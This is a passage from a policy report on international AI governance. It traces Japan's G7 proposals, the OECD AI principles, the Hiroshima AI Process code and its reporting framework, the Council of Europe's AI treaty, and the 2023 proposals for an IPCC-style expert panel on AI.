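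Accounts of what the ministers agreed differ slightly. Tsuchiya (2018), an official of the ministry, writes in *Towards AI Network Society* that Takaichi proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" and that the other countries agreed. The Japan Times (2016) was more cautious, reporting that Takaichi said she had general support for further discussion. In their joint declaration (G7, 2016), the ministers mentioned AI only in a list of emerging technologies, between 5G and robotics, and did not mention the guidelines.

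The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' transcript of the closing event, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), also suggests that AI was mainly a Japanese interest. Takaichi said the G7 should develop AI principles with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who spoke after her discussed internet access, data flows and connected devices but did not mention AI. The ministers had agreed to keep talking, leaving all decisions about law to national governments.

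The talks continued, and in July 2017 an expert group set up by the ministry finished draft guidelines, adding a ninth principle on making AI systems work together. The experts wanted countries to share the guidelines as "non-binding soft law" and to avoid an "excessive burden on developers". According to Tsuchiya, G7 ministers meeting in Turin that September cited the Japanese draft as an example of a useful exchange of views. A month later the ministry and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris.

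### Charlevoix and the OECD Principles

At their June 2018 summit, G7 leaders made twelve commitments on AI in the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The first commitment was to "human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI". Japan had addressed its principles to developers, but the G7 leaders mostly listed things that governments would promote, such as research, retraining, women's participation and the use of AI by small firms.

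At Charlevoix, the leaders left the rules to each country. They promised that AI would respect "applicable frameworks" for privacy, meaning each country's existing laws, and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct on digital security. The clearest limit they placed on national law concerned trade and protected companies from governments. They objected to governments that force foreign companies to hand over technology or source code, or that require data to stay in the country without good reason.

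The OECD then wrote the text on which the G7 would later build. An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. OECD governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May that year. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI:

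- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should be able to learn when they are dealing with AI, and to challenge its output if it harms them.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- Those who build and run them should be accountable for how they work.

Another five recommendations are for governments, on research, infrastructure, regulation, jobs and international cooperation. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. On regulation, the OECD advises governments only to "review and adapt, as appropriate" their existing rules, so a country could pass a strict AI law or none at all and still follow the recommendation.

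This looseness probably helped it spread. G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it in June 2019, and by May 2024 it had 47 adherents, according to the OECD (2024). Its most practical contribution may have been its definition of an "AI system", which the OECD revised in November 2023 and which EU lawmakers copied almost word for word into their AI Act. In May 2024 OECD governments added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, which is close to what Japan had proposed in Takamatsu.

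### From a summit request to a code in five months

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April. They wanted to avoid incompatible standards that would hold the technology back, according to Nikkei Asia's *G-7 ministers agree to 'five principles' for assessing AI risks*. At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the leaders agreed to create a ministerial forum, the Hiroshima AI Process, by the end of the year. It would cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*, relaying a Reuters report, gives intellectual property and disinformation as examples of topics the leaders wanted it to discuss.

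On 7 September, G7 (2023) ministers endorsed an OECD report on the main risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two further texts, the Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles and a more detailed International Code of Conduct. Both are for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and the eleven principles correspond to eleven actions in the code. In shortened form, developers should:

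1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Find and fix weaknesses, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish what their systems can and can't do, and what people should and shouldn't use them for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other companies, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
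6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
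11. Take care over training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

In the October statement the G7 (2023) leaders also told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. Ministers agreed the *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework* on 1 December, and leaders endorsed it five days later. It combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and a programme of joint projects. Ministers also added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, and extended the principles to "all AI actors", which brought in companies that use or sell other developers' systems.

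### What developers should do before and after release

Much of the work falls before release. Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a developer should have both its own staff and independent outsiders test a system, in secure conditions and at several stages. One suggested method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The tests should cover seven groups of risks:

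- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, for instance from systems that control physical equipment
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and other harm to individuals or communities
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

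Self-replicating models show how far the G7's worries had moved since the IPAI mandate of 2018, which listed no risk of that kind.

Developers should also keep records of their datasets and development decisions. They should restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. But the code does not specify a test result that should stop a release. Its general limit is that companies should not build or deploy systems that, among other things, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Each company decides for itself whether its system would do so.

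Once a system is on the market, the developer should watch for misuse and newly discovered weaknesses, and fix them. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who find and report flaws. For every significant new release, the developer should publish a transparency report covering its safety evaluations, the system's important limitations and the results of red-teaming, and keep the report up to date. It should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The code sets no deadline for sharing this information and does not define how serious an incident must be to qualify.

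### Why the G7 did not try to write one law

G7 governments called their goal "interoperability", meaning that countries keep different laws but make them similar enough for a company to satisfy several at once. A developer could, for example, run one set of safety tests and use the results for a regulator in Brussels, a customer in Tokyo and a government agency in Washington. Harmonisation would go further and require every country to adopt the same rules.

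Harmonisation was not a realistic option in 2023. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Hiroki Habuka divided the G7 members into two camps. The EU and Canada favoured comprehensive, binding law, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors.

| Government | Approach in 2023 | New binding duties for AI companies |
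| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | One law for all sectors, the AI Act, then in its final negotiations | Many, with fines, to take effect in stages from 2025 |
| Japan | Existing laws and voluntary guidelines | None |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators apply five common principles, each in its own field | None |
| United States | A voluntary risk framework, company pledges and, from October, an executive order | Developers of the largest models had to report safety tests to the government |

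The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU was not going to drop it for a G7 text. The US Congress had passed no comparable law, and President Biden could not promise that it would. Japan's government thought voluntary guidelines could keep up with the technology better than a statute. A single law for all of them would have required at least one of these governments to give up its approach, so the G7 wrote into the code that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing it.

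Members agreed that regulation should be "risk-based", though CSIS warned that they meant different things by it. The EU sorts systems into four risk classes by purpose, treating social scoring by governments as unacceptable, for instance, and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Under the American framework, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an organisation estimates how likely and how serious the harm from each system would be. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU because it is used in hiring, but in the United States its developer could test it, find little bias and rate the risk as low.

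Technical standards might narrow this gap by giving testers common measurements. But Habuka pointed out that the G7 had not explained how standards would connect to regulation, so a company could meet an international standard and still break a national rule.

Socol de la Osa, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, later compared AI regulation across the G7 with the code and found "a high degree of interoperability". This is encouraging, but the code is so loosely worded that national rules can easily be compatible with it. It would be stronger evidence of interoperability if a regulator in one country accepted work that a company did for a regulator in another, but the code has no procedure for that.

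### Countries outside the G7

On 2 May 2024, at an OECD meeting, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to broaden support for the code beyond the G7. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* counts 49 countries and regions in the group when it launched, most of them OECD members. Governments join by supporting the principles and the code, and take on no legal duty.

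By March 2026 the group had grown to 66 countries and regions, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Japan had also created a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations, which grew from 16 members in February 2025 to 38. The Friends met in Tokyo that March and agreed an action plan. In *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, Terakawa saw this as a move from setting principles to putting them into practice.

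*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that organisations from 13 Friends countries could not yet submit reports under the code. The OECD accepted reports only from organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or the GPAI or had adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation. This rule excluded organisations in Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, among others, although their governments had endorsed the process. It also excluded Chinese developers, because China met none of these conditions.

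### Thirty-nine questions

The G7 had promised in the code to provide tools to help keep companies accountable. Italy took this up during its 2024 presidency, and in March ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes the mandate as monitoring "voluntary application". Twenty organisations from ten countries tried a draft questionnaire that summer, and the OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025.

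The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies described how they assessed risks, how they managed them and protected their systems, what they published, how they assigned responsibility, how they labelled AI-generated content, what safety research they paid for and how their work benefited society. Most questions were open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. The OECD then put each company's answers online under its name.

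Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had promised in advance to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. Twelve reported by late April, and Amazon followed at the end of October. The OECD lists 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to 19 November.

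Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral do not appear on that list in either year, and Amazon, which reported in 2025, has not done so in 2026. Many of the organisations on it develop no frontier models, including a preparatory school in South Korea, the Paris public transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency.

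This broadening was deliberate. Version 2.0 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, introduced after a pilot, invites reports from companies that use or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it. It can be useful to know how a hospital software firm handles AI risk. But while 35 reports in a year indicate broad interest in the scheme, they are much weaker evidence that the G7 is reaching the companies for which it wrote the code.

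### What the answers contained

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, summarised in its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company adds extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks or similar technical labels. Several participants said that writing the report had helped them internally, because legal, technical and management staff had to work out who was responsible for what.

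Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses and interviewed people who had helped to design the framework or used it. The researchers were less impressed with the detail in the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, one concentrated on specific models and the other ten mixed the two, so readers could rarely make direct comparisons. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Many described red-teaming, but few gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it worked.

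This was partly because many of the questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by saying it has a policy. On privacy, for example, companies generally confirmed that they had policies but explained little about how they removed personal details from training data.

Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and instead linked to documents they had published elsewhere. Such links can save repetition, but a company may later change the linked page, hiding what it originally reported. Much of this criticism applies to large developers, which is more notable because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give money to Brookings.

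### One clause and one company's answer

In the introduction to the code, the G7 asks organisations to apply the eleven actions to the design, development, deployment and use of their systems "when and as applicable". Because the code is voluntary, each organisation decides for itself when an action applies.

TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, published its report on 28 May 2025. According to Bogen and colleagues, it marked several sections "not applicable", saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems. That may well be a fair answer, since the G7 wrote the code with the most advanced models in mind, and a firm that doesn't build or run them would have little to report about protecting their weights.

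But the answer depends on what "advanced" means. The OECD's definition for the reporting framework covers more or less any software that learns to produce predictions, content or recommendations. TELUS Digital evidently used a narrower one. The OECD did not have to decide which applied, because it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before it publishes them. A developer of powerful models could use the same clause to skip an awkward question, and the OECD would publish that answer too.

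### The case against the code and the case for it

The code's most serious weakness is the lack of verification. The OECD warns that a company's appearance on its site does not certify that the company follows the code. The code carries no penalty for reporting something false or for not reporting at all. A company that makes a false report might be embarrassed if a journalist or former employee exposes it, and national consumer law might apply.

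The code's loose wording makes compliance even harder to verify. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur more than a dozen times in its eight pages. An auditor could check whether a developer tested for biological risks, but would struggle to show that it had failed to do so "as appropriate". The G7 also wrote that organisations "commit" to certain steps, although no company had to sign the code.

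Ranking the reports could have put some pressure on the weaker companies. The OECD found that participants strongly objected to this because a ranking might punish honesty and discourage others from reporting. Their objection is reasonable, since a firm that admits to a problem could rank below one that hides it, but they also have an interest in not being ranked. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped to design the framework had submitted a report when Bogen and colleagues did their study.

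CAIDP told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights. It asked them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. CAIDP also belongs to the Partners' Community, so it evidently thinks the process is worth supporting as a first step.

The strongest argument for the code is that G7 governments produced it quickly, five months after their leaders asked for it. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entering into force, and its first duties applied only in February 2025. The G7 presented its code as guidance for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and it arrived early enough to be useful as a stopgap.

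Supporters also point to its reach. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, no other transparency scheme had comparable support from governments and companies, especially American developers. This was a fair claim in 2025, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all answered the same questionnaire, which no law anywhere then required. But the scheme covers only companies that volunteer, and a regulator would probably worry most about those that don't.

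The third defence is that legislators can use the code as a template. Japan offers good evidence for this. Its ministries issued AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 that are in line with the code, as CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* notes. Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, commits the government to helping write international norms. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* expects the government to do so partly through the Hiroshima Process. The act contains only basic principles and a general framework, so in Japan the code has so far shaped guidance more than binding duties.

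The European evidence is weaker. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act told CSIS the code had directly inspired some sections. The paper gives Article 52, on transparency, as an example, but the Commission had already proposed an Article 52 on transparency in 2021, two years before the code existed. The G7 text may have influenced what negotiators added to the article late in 2023, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content.

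Hersey (2025) observed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Companies may therefore have adopted some of the good practice they reported because a binding law was coming, and the voluntary code helped to make that practice visible.

### Kananaskis and the turn towards adoption

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending the American requirement to report safety tests. Canada's AI bill lapsed the same month when the parliamentary session ended. By the time G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, that June, the United States no longer had the binding rules it had added to the voluntary code, and Canada had lost the bill that would have added its own.

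On 17 June the leaders issued a statement called *AI for Prosperity*. They concentrated on economic growth, the use of AI in government and helping small and medium-sized companies adopt it, and launched a G7 AI Adoption Roadmap. They kept the Hiroshima Process but changed its purpose. In the roadmap, which CAIDP quotes, they planned to "leverage the outcomes" of the process "to foster trust", so that more businesses would feel comfortable using AI.

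The change was smaller than it looks next to the 2023 code, since leaders at Charlevoix had already promised to promote "commercial adoption of AI" and Japan's first proposals had also aimed to spread the technology. However, the attention to dangerous capabilities that had made the Hiroshima code unusual had faded. Building trust can serve both safety and adoption, because people have good reason to avoid untested systems. But a government that mainly wants more companies to use AI has less reason to press developers for evidence that might discourage those companies.

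Digital ministers met in Montréal on 9 December 2025, at the end of Canada's presidency. They recognised the reporting framework's role in building user trust and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". They also asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. Almost a year later, the OECD was still publishing companies' answers without checking them.

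## The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, 2019 to 2026

While the G7 was writing its voluntary code, all its members were taking part in treaty talks in Strasbourg. The talks produced the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding on states, but it was still not in force in December 2026.

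The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and has 46 members. They include all 27 EU countries, but the Council is separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court that applies it.

Unlike the G7, the Council of Europe has an established procedure for drafting treaties. It also has a permanent staff and some success in attracting countries from other continents. The United States, Canada and Japan had all joined its 2001 convention on cybercrime. The Council's members also share a body of human rights law, so negotiators could start by applying that law to AI. But the G7 countries still disagreed about binding rules for companies during the negotiations.

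### Five years of talks

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers, where member governments take decisions, asked a preparatory committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. The preparatory committee's study of December 2020 discussed a "framework convention", which sets broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to apply them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) lists the study's reasons for favouring this form: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and more states would agree to a looser text.

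A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence began negotiating the treaty in 2022. The Council of Europe's 46 members had votes, and eleven other states took part without voting: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

Votes mattered little in the talks. Hoxtell's interview-based study, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), found that the Commission and the United States dominated them. The Commission also delayed the talks, because EU governments were still arguing over their own AI Act and did not give it a mandate until November 2022. Serious negotiation started in spring 2023.

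By then governments had moved the drafting into a closed group. The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but they had little time to do so. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group was faster and that negotiating positions had been leaking. CAIDP, one of the organizations excluded from the drafting, blamed non-member states for the "secretive procedure".

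Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the protection they offered had shrunk. The first draft, from June 2022, covered both public and private actors. It also gave people the right to see relevant records, to get human review and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. In July 2023 the negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. The right to know lasted a little longer, but the final text requires states only to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

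The committee finished in March 2024, and ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

### What a state takes on

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. The treaty covers activities from a system's design through its retirement that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that screens benefit claims for a city.

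Each state must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human dignity, equality and privacy, and that make AI systems transparent, reliable and subject to oversight. Someone must also be accountable for the harm these systems cause. "Maintain" means that a state may rely on existing laws if they meet the treaty's requirements, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty.

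The treaty requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce harm from AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the harm's severity and probability, continue throughout a system's life, and include written records. They should require testing before first use "where appropriate". States must also consider whether some uses call for a ban, but each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. The Council of Europe offers a voluntary assessment method, HUDERIA, developed with the Alan Turing Institute in London, that countries outside the treaty can also use.

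The part on remedies is more concrete. Suppose the city's system recommends stopping a resident's benefit, and an official agrees. The state must have measures to ensure that the city documents the system, the resident can get enough information to contest the decision, and she can complain to a competent authority. These duties apply only if the system could "significantly affect" human rights, and the resident is owed the information needed to contest the decision only if the system at least "substantially informed" it. Each state may decide what those phrases mean.

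### What falls outside

The treaty covers ordinary police work but not national defence. It also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, whoever carries them out, but those activities must still comply with international law.

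On national security, the usual positions were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, according to Hoxtell, partly to stop governments with poor human rights records from joining while exempting their surveillance. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the result as a "blanket exemption". That is fair as a description of the treaty's own duties, but a government that used AI for unlawful surveillance would still violate any human rights treaties it had ratified. Its citizens would, however, lose the documentation that might help them find out about the violation.

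### Who checks

Once the treaty is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each member must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and companies. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and propose amendments. It has no fixed timetable, its recommendations are not binding, and it cannot impose penalties. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

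Most of the checking would therefore happen within each state, which must have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The conference has no equivalent of the IPCC to supply it with evidence and may only propose ways to "engage relevant expertise".

### The company clause

Negotiators argued longest over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover only public authorities and their contractors, with each state free to add other companies. The Commission wanted companies covered by default, with a possible exemption for states that asked for one.

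The United States took this position because Congress had passed no AI law, and without one the Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies much more easily than to companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported Washington. The talks stalled in January 2024, and Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that these countries and Israel had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* pointed out that the treaty would have had much less reach without them.

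By contrast, a coalition of civil society groups, whose published appeals included ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. Companies lobbied relatively little in the meetings. Hoxtell found that they realised early that the treaty would probably create no new direct duties for them, and fewer of their representatives attended after the July 2023 draft.

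The Commission had less reason to insist on a strict treaty than its public position suggested. The AI Act would apply to EU companies whatever the negotiators in Strasbourg agreed, and many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about attracting signatories than about a strict text.

Under the final compromise, every state must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

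Hoxtell counts this as a victory for the American side, which is mostly right. A state that picks "other measures" still has an obligation and must report on what it has done, but it might not have to do much. According to the explanatory report, the obligation "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and voluntary measures can count. A government could therefore cite its companies' reports under the Hiroshima code as part of its compliance with a binding treaty.

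In their declarations, Norway said it will apply the treaty's duties to companies, the EU said it will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports, however, that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors. Stoyanova thinks applying the duties and taking other measures are hard to tell apart in practice, since both leave the details to national law.

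### What it means for a frontier developer

The treaty binds states, so it would place no direct obligations on frontier developers. In the EU, developers already have to follow the more detailed AI Act. In the United States, even ratification might change very little for a company selling chatbots to the public, because the federal government could choose "other measures" and cite voluntary commitments.

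Sales to governments are the main exception. If a welfare agency used a developer's model to help decide claims, its government would have to ensure documentation and a way to complain, and would probably pass some of that work to the developer by contract. The treaty would not normally cover a contract with an army or an intelligence service.

The research exemption also covers most work on unreleased models. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is less clear whether the exemption still applies when a company's own staff use a powerful model for months before its release.

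The voluntary Hiroshima code is more detailed than the treaty on the dangers specific to frontier models. It recommends that developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons and that they protect model weights, neither of which the treaty mentions.

### Signed by many, ratified by one

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified the treaty.

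| G7 participant | Signed | Ratified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | No |
| France | Not separately; the EU acts for it | No |
| Germany | Not separately; the EU acts for it | No |
| Italy | Not separately; the EU acts for it | No |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | No |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No |
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |

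The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. On that record, four more ratifications were needed. Even if they had all arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027, because of a waiting period of at least three months. The Council of Europe's page already lists the EU under "Parties", so readers may think the treaty is in force.

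France, Germany and Italy are missing because, under EU law, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the AI Act already covers most of what the treaty does. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The EU now wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. Under the Council's decision on EUR-Lex, if the EU cannot get those votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU.

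While the EU acts alone, its 27 member states cannot supply any of the three ratifications that the treaty needs from the Council of Europe's 46 members. Those ratifications must come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Before the treaty opened for signature, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* doubted that the Senate would approve any major new human rights treaty. The negotiators weakened the company clause largely to get an American signature, and the United States has so far signed the treaty but not ratified it.

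### Whether it adds anything

Critics say the treaty mostly repeats what human rights law already requires. The drafters partly agree, stating in their explanatory report that no provision is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them.

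Stoyanova is more hopeful. She argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, and that the treaty's principles could guide courts in applying human rights law to AI. The Strasbourg court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the human rights convention. But it has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, so this would benefit only people in Europe, who already have the most protection.

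The objection is strongest for EU countries, which are subject to both the court and the AI Act. It is weaker for countries with no AI law, because the duties to provide an oversight body, usable information and a complaints route could require real changes there. Albania and Uruguay may be in this position when they ratify.

Supporters reply that no other binding text on AI is open to countries in every region. The cybercrime convention is an encouraging precedent, because it also began with few ratifications, took effect in 2004 and later spread well beyond Europe. Hoxtell reports that countries including Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea have shown interest in observing the Council of Europe's work on AI.

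Countries that helped to negotiate the treaty can sign it at any time. The rest, including China, India and every country in Africa, must wait until it is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

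## New calls for an expert panel from 2023 and the dispute over the climate model

Politicians and technology executives returned to the idea of an expert panel in 2023, while negotiators in the G7 and in Strasbourg were still drafting rules. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of AI developers and academics signed a statement that ranked the risks of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and governments had to judge how credible the warning was.

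At the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for "a similar body to the IPCC for climate", in which scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators would explain the risks and benefits of AI. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she also wanted Europe and its partners to develop a global framework for AI risks and eventually bring in the rest of the UN. Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, echoed her comments, according to Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023). Von der Leyen repeated the call in the European Parliament three days after the summit speech, and The Peninsula quoted her as wanting "tech companies and independent experts" on the panel as well as scientists. Like Macron five years earlier, she did not explain who would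 approve the panel's findings.

People who ran AI companies were asking for much the same thing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that oversight of the industry could start with a body like the IPCC, as Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind then running the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed such a body in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), which the Financial Times published on 19 October. They aimed their proposal at the AI safety summit that Britain would host at Bletchley Park two weeks later.

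Von der Leyen and the executives wanted a panel for somewhat different reasons. For von der Leyen, a panel would supplement the AI Act, which the EU was already negotiating. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against "over-regulating" before lawmakers understood what AI was and how fast it was developing. A sceptic could suspect them of using a panel to postpone regulation, though few legislators in 2023 could have said what the leading models could do.

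### The International Panel on AI Safety

A week later Suleyman and Schmidt published a fuller version with five others. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out seven design principles. Their co-authors were Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND; the historian Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In shortened form, the panel should:

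- include experts from around the world
- let scientists lead, free of commercial bias
- concentrate on safety and security
- protect companies' intellectual property, so that they feel comfortable sharing detailed information
- stay out of regulation and policymaking
- develop internationally recognised benchmarks, meaning standard tests of what AI systems can do
- have stable funding that leaves its analysis independent

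The panel would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and the likely dates of technological milestones. It would have no power to regulate, and it would cover only safety and security, leaving subjects such as jobs and copyright to others. This remit is much narrower than the IPAI's in 2018.

Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that the panel would work "in the same way" as the IPCC, with computer scientists and researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". But government delegates run the IPCC's plenary and approve its summaries, and their involvement gives the summaries political weight. The proposed panel would have synthesised research as the IPCC does, but without governments, so it would have resembled a scientific academy more than the IPCC.

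The proposed panel would have gone further than the climate panel in one respect. Suleyman and colleagues wanted it to help produce measures of AI progress where agreed ones did not exist, which comes close to doing new research. They described it as "initially" a fact-finding exercise but did not explain what might come later. They left funding, governance and how to win over governments for further discussion.

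### Designs from researchers

Academics had started on those questions that summer. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work of international governance among four possible bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert agreement on opportunities and risks
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance
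- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to give more of the world access to advanced systems
- an AI Safety Project, to provide researchers with the computing power and models they need for safety work

The commission was their version of an IPCC. Its experts would assess subjects such as AI's use in development, the effect of regulation on innovation, and capabilities with both civilian and military uses. They suggested that it could adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy was the main concern. But they doubted that a politically representative commission could build scientific consensus, and thought that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the pace of change. Eleven people signed the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four months later, Bengio agreed to lead the expert report that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

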